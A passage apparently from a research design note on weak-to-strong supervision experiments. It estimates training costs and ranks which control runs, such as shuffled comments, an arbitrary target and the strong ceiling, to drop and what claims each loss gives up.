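Collecting 4,000 changes with verified defects could easily cost more than training. Six of the runs train the strong model, so three repetitions make 18 training runs. If each took under two hours, as in the study with nine agents, all 18 would finish within 36 hours on one machine. Cutting the test set is still a poor way to save money, because it weakens every comparison.

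If the team does have to drop runs, this order loses the least for the claim in this design:

| Drop | What the team can no longer claim |
|---|---|
| Easily copied errors | That the result would survive a supervisor with more predictable mistakes |
| Arbitrary target | That the training can convey a target the model couldn't guess |
| Strong ceiling | Any PGR, or that a failure was due to weak supervision |
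| Shuffled comments | That the content of the comments mattered, and not just their form |
| Own comments | That the supervisor's comments did more than the model's own would have |

The ceiling needs to be measured only if the student fails, since a student that beats its supervisor and the baselines has already shown there was room to improve. The order of cuts changes for a paper about human oversight, where the run with easily copied errors should be among the last to be cut. Every version of the experiment should include the prompted model, since it needs no training and the main claim depends on it.
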